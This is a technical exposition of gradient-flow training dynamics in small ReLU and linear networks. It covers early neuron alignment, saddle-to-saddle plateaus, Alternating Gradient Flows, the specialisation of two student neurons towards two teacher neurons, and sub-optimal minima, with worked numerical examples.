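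### The starting angle picks the direction

The special directions come from the function

$$G(u)=u\cdot D(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\sigma(u\cdot x)\big]$$

which measures how strongly a neuron pointing along $u$ correlates with the labels. A neuron with a positive readout weight moves uphill on $G$ over the unit sphere, and one with a negative readout weight moves downhill. On a finite data set, $D$ changes only when a neuron starts or stops responding to some example. The sphere therefore splits into finitely many regions, and each contains at most one place where a neuron can settle. Maennel and colleagues call these places extremal vectors. (Boursier and Flammarion's theorem also assumes that $G$ has no saddle points, since a neuron could stall at one just as a whole network does.)

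Two perpendicular inputs are enough to show how much the angle can matter. Let the input $(1,0)$ have label 1 and the input $(0,1)$ have label ½, and train a single ReLU neuron with a positive readout weight and $|a|=\|w\|=0.001$:

| Initial signs of $w$ | Examples it responds to | Direction it turns towards | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | both | $(2,1)$ | 0 |
| first positive, second negative | first | $(1,0)$ | 1/16 |
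| first negative, second positive | second | $(0,1)$ | 1/4 |
| both negative | neither | does not move | 5/16 |

Two starting points, one degree above and one degree below the horizontal axis, are 0.000035 apart, and their initial losses differ by less than $10^{-8}$. Training from the first ends at a perfect fit, while training from the second ends at a loss of 1/16. Making the initial weights smaller does not change these outcomes, as with the wedges of the one-neuron model.

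*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) studies any number of perpendicular inputs. Each neuron turns towards the sum of label times input, taken over the examples that it responded to at the start and whose labels match the sign of its readout weight. It soon stops responding to the rest. With $n$ such examples there are on the order of $2^n$ possible directions, so a wide network keeps many distinct kinds of neuron.

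The number drops when there are many more examples than input dimensions. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) considers data from a fixed distribution in $d$ dimensions. Once the number of examples exceeds something of order $d\log d$, every extremal vector lies close to an extremal vector of the infinite data set. For symmetric inputs and a one-neuron teacher the infinite data set has a single such direction, and for a linear teacher it has two. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture, but have not proved, that any small teacher network leads to a small number.

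For a linear teacher with Gaussian inputs, a neuron's starting angle does not determine which direction it turns towards. If the target is $\beta\,\theta_*\cdot x$, with $\theta_*$ a unit vector and $\beta$ positive, then $D(w)=\frac{1}{2}\beta\theta_*$ for every $w$, as in the example with constant $D$. Neurons with positive readout weights turn towards $\theta_*$ and the others towards $-\theta_*$. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for every neuron when training uses one random example at a time, the initial weights are small enough, and no neuron starts more than 120 degrees from its goal direction. With four or more neurons, infinitely many other arrangements also fit the target perfectly, and training would never leave any of them, but training from small weights doesn't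 reach them.

In this case a neuron's initial angle to $\theta_*$ determines how much it contributes. The sum $|a|+s\,\theta_*\cdot w$ grows exponentially at the same rate for all neurons, while the difference shrinks. A neuron's final strength $|a|\,\|w\|$ is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its initial sum. If two neurons start with weights of the same size and $|a|=\|w\|$, one that starts 60 degrees from $\theta_*$ ends up 2.25 times as strong as one that starts at 90 degrees.

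### Simple solutions, and a data set that wide networks fail to fit

Neurons that point in the same direction act as one neuron, so alignment makes a wide network behave like a narrow one. Maennel and colleagues trained 200 hidden neurons on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The network usually learned the zigzag of straight lines through the five points when the initial weights were small, and an irregular curve through them when the weights were larger. When they multiplied one random initialisation by smaller and smaller factors, the curve gradually straightened, and at a factor of 0.1 the pieces looked linear. They also argued that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the learned function approaches one of finitely many functions that depend only on the data, not on the network's width.

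The same mechanism can leave too few directions to fit the data. Maennel and colleagues noticed that some data sets with only positive labels have a single extremal vector, so in the limit the whole network is equivalent to one neuron. Boursier and Flammarion's first paper follows such a case to the end of training. The data set has three examples with inputs near −1, 0 and 1. The outer labels are close to 1, and the middle label is positive but below ⅙. Two neurons can fit these points exactly, but if the initial scale is below some fixed threshold, gradient flow ends at the least-squares straight line, however many neurons the network has.

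Suppose the inputs are −0.95, 0 and 0.95, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. With the bias as a second coordinate, the inputs become $(-0.95,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.95,1)$, and the average of label times input is $(0,0.7)$. Every neuron with a positive readout weight turns to this direction, except those that respond to no example, which never move. A neuron pointing in this direction gives the same output on all three inputs, so the network learns the constant 0.7 and stops at a loss of 0.09.

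It cannot leave because no available neuron would lower the loss. The errors are now 0.6 in the middle and −0.3 at both ends. A small positive neuron that responds only to the right-hand point would help, but alignment has left no such neuron. Negative neurons cannot help because a ReLU neuron's output at the middle point is never more than the average of its outputs at the two ends, so any negative neuron that corrects the middle does at least as much harm at the ends.

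This does not contradict the theorems showing that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum, because those theorems assume a smooth activation or infinitely many examples, so that some neurons always remain in every direction. Boursier and Flammarion's result requires ReLU, finite data and initial readout weights at least as large as the input weights ($|a|\geq\|w\|$), which fixes the signs of the readout weights. If the readout weights start smaller, some change sign during alignment, and the network does fit the three points. But on a data set that needed eight neurons, a network that started this way still ended up equivalent to five. The three-example run ends at a local minimum if $|a|>\|w\|$ initially for every neuron. If the two are equal, it can end at a saddle where some neurons have shrunk to zero.

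Failing to fit the training data is sometimes an advantage. In their second paper, Boursier and Flammarion studied labels generated by a linear function plus noise. They proved, for a restricted kind of input distribution, that with at least about $d^3\log d$ examples a network of any width ends close to the least-squares solution instead of fitting the noise. They call the number of examples at which this begins the optimisation threshold. Simplicity bias usually means that a network learns simple functions first and complicated ones later, but here the network never learns the complicated ones.

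Their experiment dropped the restrictions and used 10,000 neurons, five Gaussian inputs and stochastic gradient descent. The threshold was at about 3,000 examples, or 600 per input dimension, which is a lot. With 500 examples, the network fitted the noise, and only 31% of the neurons lay close to the least-squares direction (a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value). With 5,000 examples, 91% did, and the loss on new data was near the noise level. A few neurons still fitted individual points, so the match with least squares was not exact. Boursier and Flammarion point out that diffusion models and in-context learning show a similar switch at smaller sample sizes, but they do not know whether early alignment is the cause there.

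### One pattern at a time

Alignment ends when the fastest-growing neurons become large enough to affect the output. The loss then drops, and the network often arrives near another saddle, where the weights of the remaining small neurons begin to change direction again. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

The standard example is a linear network, and its analysis goes back to Saxe and colleagues in 2014. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, and the network has several outputs. Everything it can learn is in the matrix of average products between outputs and inputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength $\sigma_k$, the singular value. If the two layers start aligned with these patterns, each pattern evolves by itself, exactly like the two-weight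 model with equal weights. The strength $m_k$ that the network has learned obeys

$$\frac{dm_k}{dt}=2m_k(\sigma_k-m_k)$$

A pattern that starts at a tiny $m_0$ takes about $\ln(\sigma_k/m_0)/(2\sigma_k)$ to reach half its final strength. For singular values 4, 2 and 1 and $m_0=10^{-6}$, these times are 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5, then to 0, with a plateau before each drop. Squaring $m_0$ to $10^{-12}$ roughly doubles the length of the plateaus, but the drops take as long as before.

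Learning can happen in stages even if the weights do not start aligned with the data. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) solves the case where one layer starts at zero and the other at a small random matrix whose squared scale is proportional to $\rho$. The network's directions line up with those of the data in a time that does not depend on $\rho$, while the loss stays at its initial value. The singular values then emerge on the slower scale $\ln(1/\rho)$. At time $\tau\ln(1/\rho)$ the network has learned the patterns with singular values above $1/(2\tau)$, as far as its width allows, which agrees with the formula for a single pattern. In very large networks the singular values lie so close together that the steps in the loss merge into a smooth curve, so a loss curve without visible steps does not rule out this kind of learning.

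Minibatch noise seems to leave the sequence of learning stages intact. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled stochastic gradient descent on deep linear networks with aligned layers and found that the noise along a pattern peaks before the network has fully learned that pattern. Experiments without the alignment assumption gave qualitatively the same result. This need not hold for every loss or learning rate, since noise can keep a run stuck at the saddles Ziyin and colleagues describe.

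### Two causes of plateaus

Zhang and colleagues explain why a network with a hundred hidden units leaves a saddle as if it had only one more unit than it was effectively using there. Gradient flow preserves certain constraints on the weights, such as two units having proportional weights. The weights that satisfy such a constraint form what they call an invariant manifold. If the path out of a saddle runs close to the manifold with one more effective unit, it leads to the best solution with that many units, which is usually another saddle. In this account, a simple function is one that needs few units. Linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, ReLU networks add kinks, convolutional networks add kernels, and attention models add heads.

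Something must hold the path close to the manifold, and Zhang and colleagues identify two different mechanisms.

In a linear network, small weights grow along each pattern in the data at a rate equal to that pattern's singular value, so the weights along the strongest pattern grow fastest in every unit. By the time they have grown from an initial scale $\varepsilon$ to about 1, the weights along the next pattern have reached only about $\varepsilon^{1-\sigma_2/\sigma_1}$. This is about 0.03 when $\sigma_1=4$, $\sigma_2=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$.

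In linear self-attention (attention without the softmax), the initial weights determine which head grows first. A head's output depends on the product of its key and query weights, so its relative growth rate rises as those weights grow. The equation $dv/dt=v^2$ behaves similarly. If two units start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second has reached only 0.099 when the first reaches 1, at time 89.9. Under exponential growth, the first would have stayed 10% larger.

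Zhang and colleagues used simulations to confirm predictions that follow from this distinction. Making all singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in attention models, where differences between the heads remained. Adding units hardly changed the loss curves of linear networks, whereas adding heads to attention models shortened the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest initial values lie closer together.

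Saddle-to-saddle learning can occur even when training does not start near a saddle. In linear networks with large, low-rank initial weights, which lie near an invariant manifold, the loss first dropped quickly and then went through a series of plateaus.

The theory for training dynamics covers only some two-layer networks. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so its weights also line up along one pattern. But proportional weights do not stay proportional under tanh, so nothing then guides the path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not generally learn this way. For deeper networks, they offer a conjecture and examples.

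### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) models the sequence of plateaus and drops with an algorithm that predicts which neuron grows next, when it grows, and how far the loss falls. The algorithm divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are still tiny, and active ones. All neurons start dormant.

The first step covers a plateau. The active neurons sit at a minimum of their own loss, and what they leave unexplained is the residual $r(x)=y(x)-f(x)$. Each dormant neuron, with weights $\theta_i$ and output $f_i$, has a utility

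$$U_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x;\theta_i)\,r(x)\big]$$

Before any neuron is active this is the neuron's correlation with the labels, the same quantity that drives early alignment. Dormant neurons do not affect one another. Each turns so as to increase its utility at unit length, and grows according to

$$\frac{d\|\theta_i\|}{dt}=\kappa\,\|\theta_i\|^{\kappa-1}\,\bar U_i$$

Here $\bar U_i$ is the utility at unit length, and $\kappa$ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's output. It is 2 for a linear or ReLU neuron and 3 for a simple attention head.

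The algorithm adds up $\kappa\bar U_i$ over time for every dormant neuron. A neuron's jump time is when this sum reaches a threshold, which is $\ln(1/\|\theta_i(0)\|)$ for $\kappa=2$ and $1/\|\theta_i(0)\|-1$ for $\kappa=3$. These thresholds depend on the initial scale in the same way as the escape times of the two-layer and three-layer chains, respectively. The first neuron to reach its threshold becomes active.

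In the second step the active neurons, including the new one, follow gradient flow on the loss until they settle, which produces the drop in the loss. An active neuron can shrink and become dormant again. The new residual then defines new utilities, the dormant neurons continue from the sizes and directions they had reached, and the two steps repeat until no dormant neurons are left or the network is at a local minimum.

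So the winner isn't always the neuron with the best direction. Suppose neuron A has $\kappa\bar U=1$, neuron B has $\kappa\bar U=0.6$ but starts ten times larger, and both already point in their final directions. Their jump times are:

| Initial sizes of A and B | $\kappa=2$: A, B | $\kappa=3$: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 4.6, 3.8 | 99, 15 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 6.9, 7.7 | 999, 165 |
| 0.00001 and 0.0001 | 11.5, 15.4 | 100,000, 16,700 |

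For $\kappa=2$, B wins at the largest scale and A at the smaller ones. The thresholds depend only on the logarithm of the size, so as the scale shrinks, the head start matters less and the data determine which one wins. For $\kappa=3$, B wins at every scale by about the same factor, and the initial directions also keep their influence. Growth is slowest at the beginning, so much of the plateau passes while the neurons are still turning, and a neuron that starts at a poor angle falls behind and cannot catch up.

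Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm matches gradient flow, in the limit of vanishing initial weights, only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For ordinary linear networks, they conjecture that it gives the sequence of singular values, and simulations agree with this.

It also applies to a nonlinear task, adding two whole numbers modulo $p$ (the count returns to 0 after $p-1$). Each number $a$ enters the network as a fixed list of $p$ values shifted by $a$ places, and the hidden neurons square their inputs. Kunin and colleagues proved that the utility is highest when a neuron's weights are cosine waves at the strongest frequency in that list, and that it has no other local maxima. In a run with $p=20$, 18 neurons and a list made of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the waves in that order. Their formula gives loss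 levels of 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0.

### Building the network instead of waiting for it

If gradient descent from small weights adds neurons one group at a time, a training method can do the same deliberately. Maennel and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They tried out each unused neuron for a few steps, kept the one that lowered the loss most, trained all the neurons kept so far, and repeated. With many training examples, this was about as accurate as ordinary gradient descent. With few examples it was clearly worse, though averaging several such networks came closer to ordinary training. The limit of infinitely small weights therefore describes only part of what a normally initialised network does.

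Kumar and Haupt's *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* extends the idea to deep networks. The method starts with one neuron in every layer and trains this network to a minimum. It then repeatedly adds a neuron and trains the enlarged network, choosing each new neuron's layer and initial weights by rules that imitate how small weights behave at a saddle. Neuron Pursuit replaces ordinary training, so it doesn't need jump times, whereas Alternating Gradient Flows predicts how ordinary training proceeds from a given random start, including the jump times. Both methods measure, in nearly the same way, how well the output of the small weights correlates with the residual.

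Their theorem covers one step of this process. If gradient flow starts close enough to a saddle where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights, it stays there for a long time, while the small weights remain small and converge in direction. They observed empirically that after the escape, the path approached another saddle, and neurons that had become zero remained so until it arrived.

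Earlier work by Kumar and Haupt describes the first plateau of deep networks whose output scales as the $L$th power of the weights. Starting from an initial scale $\delta$, the weights take a time of order $\delta^{-(L-2)}$ to align. For $L=2$ this time is constant, as in the ReLU equations. For deeper networks, alignment takes as long as the escape from the plateau, up to a constant factor, though the weights still turn before they have grown much. The directions that individual neurons take are much less clear than in two-layer networks, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey that covers early alignment, describes the extension to deeper ReLU networks as widely open.

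### What larger initial weights change

All of this depends on the network's output being negligible at first. With larger initial weights, the neurons influence one another from the first step, so the labels alone no longer determine the direction each neuron turns towards.

Linear networks show the effect on timing. These are the times at which each pattern reaches 90% of its final strength, from the equation for $m_k$:

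| Singular value | Start at $m_0=10^{-6}$ | Start at $m_0=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.1 |

With larger initial weights, the network learns all three patterns almost together, without a plateau. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) reports the same contrast for deep linear networks, with faster convergence away from the origin. The change between the extremes is gradual. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger scale shortens the plateaus because the path passes farther from the saddles, but that the network still learns roughly from simple to complex.

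Lazy training, also known as the neural tangent kernel regime, is the opposite extreme. When a very wide network has weights of ordinary size, tiny changes to each neuron add up to a large change in the output. The network can then fit the data while every neuron stays close to its starting point, and it trains almost like a linear model. In this regime, gradient flow provably converges to a global minimum of the training loss at an exponential rate. But the neurons do not adapt to the data, and accuracy on new examples can suffer. Boursier and Flammarion separate the regimes by a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the initial weights, where $m$ is the number of neurons. With this factor, reducing $\lambda$ leads to early alignment, and without it a wide network becomes lazy.

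So on the three-point data set, gradient descent reaches the exact fit from large initial weights but stops at the straight line from small ones. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that an intermediate scale is the best compromise in practice, but note that it is even harder to analyse than either extreme.

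## Two ReLU neurons learning two features

A network that starts with small weights can sit on a plateau because some of its neurons still have small weights. A plateau can also occur after every neuron's weights have grown, if the neurons all compute the same function. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, calculated how such a plateau begins and ends.

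Saad and Solla's student network adds up the outputs of $K$ hidden units, with every output weight fixed at 1. The teacher is a network of the same kind whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is a rescaled error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and each training step uses a new random example. When the input has very many dimensions, the randomness of the examples averages out. Training can then be described by the dot products among the student's weight vectors and between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, and Saad and Solla derived exact differential equations for these dot products.

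With three units on each side, every student unit soon has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit. All three student vectors point along the sum of the teacher vectors. At small learning rates the error stays at 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a network that outputs zero. This symmetric state is unstable. If one student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by a small amount $r$, while its overlaps with the other two fall by $r/2$, the difference keeps growing. The error does not change to first order in $r$, so this growth is not visible in the loss curve while $r$ is small. Eventually each student unit matches a different teacher unit and the error falls to zero. This separation of the units is called specialisation.

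The difference grows by a factor of $e$ for every $21.7/\eta$ examples per input, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The length of the plateau is therefore inversely proportional to $\eta$ and increases logarithmically as the initial difference shrinks. Saad and Solla drew their starting overlaps from the range 0 to $10^{-12}$, although random vectors with $N$ inputs overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Growing to 1 takes about 27.6 factors of $e$ from $10^{-12}$ but 4.6 from 0.01, so their plateau is roughly six times as long as it would be for a typical random start with 10,000 inputs.

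*On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019) extended the analysis to ReLU and again found plateaus at unstable fixed points, followed by specialisation. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) still explains the escape by small initial asymmetries that grow exponentially. But equations for a few overlaps do not show whether the full landscape has bad minima elsewhere. Li and colleagues answered that question for two ReLU neurons and followed the whole training path.

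### The critical points

The student computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x)$ and the teacher $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2\cdot x)$. The teacher vectors have length 1 and are at an angle $\alpha$ of at most 90 degrees. The inputs are Gaussian, with $d$ coordinates, and training is gradient flow on the population loss. Write $k(\theta)=\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)/2\pi$ for the average product of two ReLU neurons of length 1 at an angle $\theta$. The loss is then

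$$L=\tfrac14\big(\|w_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2\big)+\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|\,k(\gamma)-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\|w_i\|\big(k(\theta_{i1})+k(\theta_{i2})\big)+k(\alpha)+\tfrac12$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the students and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between student $i$ and teacher $j$. If both student vectors are zero, only the last two terms remain. For perpendicular teachers they add up to $0.159+0.5=0.659$.

Li and colleagues found every critical point at which both student vectors are non-zero. Apart from the solution itself, all those in the teacher plane lie on the bisector, the line halfway between the two teachers. The remaining ones exist only with three or more inputs. These are their values for $\alpha=90°$:

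| Position of the students | Lengths | Loss | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the two teachers, in either order | 1 and 1 | 0 | global minimum |
| both along the bisector | add up to 1.511 | 0.0885 | saddle |
| both opposite to the bisector | add up to 0.097 | 0.657 | saddle |
| one along the bisector, one opposite | 1.511 and 0.097 | 0.0862 | saddle |
| tilted out of the teacher plane to opposite sides, each 29° from the bisector | 0.847 each | 0.0736 | saddle |

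The bisector points are critical because the two teachers pull a student on the bisector equally hard to either side. In the second and third rows, the two neurons have the same direction and so act as one. Only their total length matters, so each of these rows is a line of saddles.

The proof that the list is complete works by reducing the number of dimensions. The parts of the two student vectors outside the teacher plane must be parallel, so three dimensions are enough. If either student vector leaves the teacher plane, both must lie in the plane that contains the bisector and one outside direction. This leaves two problems in two dimensions, which can be solved using only the angles.

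None of these points is a sub-optimal minimum. Tian conjectured this in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) but could prove only part of it, and that part relied on an inequality checked numerically. In 2018, Wu, Luo and Lee proved that there are no sub-optimal minima when the teachers are perpendicular and the student vectors keep length 1. Li and colleagues removed both restrictions, but their classification covers only angles between the teachers of up to 90 degrees.

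### Turning to the bisector

While the student vectors are short, they barely affect each other, and each turns towards the bisector. Its direction $\bar w_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar w_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{2\pi\|w_i\|}\,P_i\big[(\pi-\theta_{i1})v_1+(\pi-\theta_{i2})v_2-(\pi-\gamma)\,w_{3-i}\big]$$

where $P_i$ keeps only the part at right angles to $w_i$. The first two terms are the pull of the teachers, and the last is the effect of the other student, which is negligible at first. Li and colleagues proved that the teachers' pull always has a component towards the bisector, unless the student already points exactly along it or exactly away from it.

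This is early alignment, but each student vector turns at a speed proportional to $1/\|w_i\|$, so one that starts ten times shorter turns ten times faster. In networks that also train their output weights, the turning speed does not depend on the vector's length.

The student neurons turn toward the bisector because it is the only direction with a first-order signal, meaning that the teacher's output multiplied by the input along it has a nonzero average. That average is $\cos(\alpha/2)$, or 0.71 at 90 degrees. Along the splitting direction, $v_1-v_2$, the average is zero, because swapping the two teacher neurons reverses this direction but leaves the output the same. The splitting direction has a signal only through the square of the input along it. Li and colleagues call the bisector the "easy" direction and the splitting direction the "hard" one. This distinction depends on the symmetry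 of the teacher. If its two neurons had different output weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, the average along the splitting direction would be $\frac12(c_1-c_2)\sin(\alpha/2)$, so that direction would have a first-order signal too.

Once the students point along the bisector, their lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$ follow

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=r_s-\tfrac12(r_1+r_2),\qquad r_s=2k(\alpha/2)$$

Both lengths grow at the same rate, so any initial difference between them stays fixed. The total approaches $2r_s$ as $2r_s(1-e^{-t})$. For perpendicular teachers $r_s$ is 0.755, and the loss from a very small start is

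$$L(t)\approx 0.0885+0.5706\,e^{-2t}$$

The loss is 0.659 at the start, 0.166 at time 1 and 0.090 at time 3. There is no plateau at the beginning, because with output weights of 1 the zero network is not a critical point. The only plateau comes after the loss has fallen by 87%. The two student neurons then have nearly equal weight vectors, each about $0.755$ times the unit vector along the bisector, and together they act as the best single neuron.

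### The Hessian at the symmetric saddle

The students leave this saddle by moving apart. Li and colleagues calculated the Hessian at the point where both student vectors are equal. Each eigenvector moves the two students by the same amount, either together or in opposite directions, and the eigenvalues depend on the single number

$$\lambda=\frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi r_s}$$

which is always below 1. For perpendicular teachers $\lambda$ is 0.596.

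| Direction of movement | Students move together | Students move apart |
|---|---|---|
| along the bisector | 1 | 0 |
| along the splitting direction $v_1-v_2$ | $1-\lambda=0.40$ | $-\lambda=-0.60$ |
| each of the $d-2$ directions outside the teacher plane | $1-\lambda/2=0.70$ | $-\lambda/2=-0.30$ |

The zero curvature is along the line of saddles, since moving length from one student to the other does not change the loss. Moving the students apart in any direction at right angles to the bisector lowers the loss, but a split inside the teacher plane has twice the downward curvature of any other. Only a split inside the plane turns the students towards the teachers, one student to each. Because of the difference in curvature, a split inside the plane grows a hundredfold in the time a split outside it grows tenfold.

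The saddle has $d-1$ downhill directions, so with two inputs it has only one. The line of saddles then attracts a three-dimensional set of starting points in the four-dimensional parameter space. This set is a separatrix, which divides the starting points that end at $(v_1,v_2)$ from those that end at $(v_2,v_1)$.

With three or more inputs, the set of starting points attracted to the line has too few dimensions to divide the space into separate regions. The boundary instead consists of starting points attracted to the saddles outside the teacher plane. At $\alpha=90°$, the Hessian formula gives each of these saddles exactly one downhill direction, with an eigenvalue of about $-0.24$. A path that starts very close to this boundary therefore has a further plateau, at a loss near 0.074, before the students match the teachers.

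Li and colleagues proved that many paths stay away from those saddles. If the two students start on opposite sides of the bisector along the splitting direction, as they do for half of all Gaussian starts, they remain on opposite sides, and the split in any outside direction never exceeds a fixed multiple of the split inside the plane. The multiple depends on the start. At the outside saddles, the split inside the plane is zero but the outside split is not, so the path keeps a minimum distance from these saddles. The two splits behave differently because the teachers push the students apart only inside the plane.

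### How long the escape takes

The time on the plateau depends on how far apart the students are when they arrive. Let $b$ be the gap between them along the splitting direction and $R$ their average length along the bisector. Close to the bisector,

$$\frac{db}{dt}\approx\lambda\,\frac{r_s}{R}\,b,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}\approx r_s-R$$

While $R$ is small, dividing the first equation by the second gives $db/dR\approx\lambda b/R$, so $b$ grows in proportion to $R^{\lambda}$. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, the gap grows more slowly than the lengths. The angle between the students therefore shrinks, and they appear to merge even though the distance between them is increasing.

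If the students start with average length $r_0$ and gap $b_0$, they arrive with a gap of about $b_0\,r_0^{-\lambda}$. From there the gap grows at the rate $\lambda$, as at any strict saddle. Up to a constant, the time at which the students have visibly left the bisector is then

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{r_0^{\lambda}}{b_0}$$

For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$ (no longer an activation function), $r_0$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and $b_0$ is about $\sigma$. This gives

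$$T\approx\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big)\ln\frac1\sigma+\tfrac12\ln d+\text{constant}$$

At 90 degrees the first coefficient is 0.68. With $\sigma=10^{-4}$ and $d=100$, the students start with a length of about 0.001 and a gap of about 0.0001. The gap grows to about 0.006 by the time they reach the saddle, and the formula gives 8.5 units of time plus the constant. If the gap did not grow on the way, the formula would give 15.5. Dividing $\sigma$ by ten adds 1.6 units, and multiplying the number of inputs by ten adds 1.2.

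The number of inputs matters because adding inputs makes the starting vectors longer but doesn't change the size of the gap along any one direction. Longer vectors grow by a smaller factor before they reach the saddle, and so does the gap.

The angle between the teachers has a larger effect:

| Angle between teachers | Loss at zero weights | Loss on the plateau | Most negative eigenvalue | Time added when $\sigma$ is divided by ten |
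|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.659 | 0.0885 | −0.60 | 1.6 |
| 60° | 0.804 | 0.0286 | −0.36 | 4.1 |
| 30° | 0.940 | 0.0038 | −0.17 | 11.2 |

Teacher neurons that point in similar directions are harder to distinguish, so the student neurons stay together for longer. Separating them also reduces the loss by less. When the teachers are 30 degrees apart, the plateau loss is only 0.4% of the initial loss.

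Li and colleagues tested how training time depends on the number of inputs $d$, using $\sigma=10^{-4}$, several teacher angles and five random seeds per point. They recorded when the students' combined distance from the bisector reached 0.1, and when the student weights came within 0.05 of a perfect solution. The first of these times grew roughly in proportion to $\ln d$, with a slope close to the predicted ½. The interval between the two times hardly changed with $d$, so extra inputs lengthen the plateau but not the descent after it. Five seeds are few, but the agreement is more convincing because the predicted slope was not fitted to these runs.

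### What the starting weights decide

The initial difference between the students determines which teacher each one learns. With two inputs and perpendicular teachers, we can write each vector as its coordinate along the bisector followed by its coordinate along the splitting direction, with $v_1$ on the positive side. If the students start at $(0.001,\,0.00001)$ and $(0.001,\,-0.00001)$, their second coordinates keep their signs and the students end at $v_1$ and $v_2$ respectively. Exchanging the two signs moves the starting point by only about 0.00003, but the students then end at $v_2$ and $v_1$. The distance between the final weights of the two runs is 2.

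Both runs learn the same function, since their final weights differ only in the order of the neurons. They also take the same time, since one is the mirror image of the other. A gap ten times larger at the same length would make the students leave the plateau 3.9 units earlier. If the gap were exactly zero, they would stay on the bisector and never leave the saddle. Tian describes the same contrast for any number of perpendicular teachers, where a symmetric start gets stuck at a saddle and a particular tiny perturbation of it leads to the teacher's weights.

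### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to the two teacher vectors, in either order, from all starting points except a set of zero volume. The starting weights can be large or small, and the two students can have very different lengths. The only conditions are two or more inputs, Gaussian data, the exact population loss, and teachers of length 1 at an angle of at most 90 degrees.

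The list of critical points is not enough to prove this, because the loss has a kink wherever a student vector is zero, and a path might run into it. In the one-neuron model with a trainable output weight, a quarter of all starts end that way. To show that this almost never happens here, Li and colleagues rescaled time near the kink so that the flow stays smooth there, then proved that the rescaled flow expands volume. If a set of starts with positive volume stayed near the kink, its volume would grow without limit inside a bounded region, which is impossible. The argument fails at two points, where the vanishing student points directly away from one teacher and the other student already equals the other teacher, so a separate calculation covers those. The rest of the proof shows that every path converges and that the starts leading to strict saddles have zero volume.

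The escape time requires much more of the start:

- The students have lengths within a constant factor of each other, and both are very short. The limit on their length tightens as the number of inputs grows.
- Their gap along the splitting direction is not unusually small.
- Both students start on the same side as the bisector, meaning at less than 90 degrees to it.
- They start on opposite sides of it along the splitting direction.

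A Gaussian start meets the third condition with probability ¼ and the fourth with probability ½, independently, so the theorem covers at most one Gaussian start in eight. The convergence theorem shows that the other starts also succeed, but it doesn't limit how long they take. Li and colleagues list as an open problem finding an escape time that holds with high probability for random starts.

In this model, a bad initialisation only slows training. This conclusion depends on the output weights being fixed at 1 in both student and teacher, and it does not extend to a teacher whose two neurons have opposite signs.

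## Sub-optimal minima in small ReLU networks

With two student neurons, two teacher neurons at most 90 degrees apart and every output weight fixed at 1, almost every start ends at a perfect solution. Sub-optimal minima appear when the teacher's output weights have opposite signs or when the teacher has more neurons. Most of the ones below come from a simple property of ReLU:

$$\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)+z$$

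A student neuron that points opposite to a teacher neuron has its kink in the same place, and its output differs from the teacher's only by a linear function. If the other neurons can approximate that linear function, the loss is already low, and the reversed neuron would have to pass through higher loss to turn around.

### One filter

The smallest example has a single ReLU filter. In *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this filter to several non-overlapping patches of a Gaussian input and summed the results, weighted by trainable output weights $a_i$. The teacher network has the same form, with output weights $a_i^*$. Only the filter's direction matters, because they divide its output by its norm.

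The gradient turns the student's filter towards the teacher's if the dot product $a\cdot a^*$ of their output weights is positive, and away from it if the dot product is negative. Suppose there are two patches, the teacher's output weights are 1 and −1, and the student's filter points opposite to the teacher's. The student's best output weights are then −0.47 and 0.47, so the dot product is negative and the filter stays reversed. The loss there is 0.27, compared with 0.34 for a network that always outputs zero. If the teacher's output weights are both 1, the best output weights for a reversed filter are both 0.24. The dot product is then positive, and after any small disturbance the filter turns towards the teacher's.

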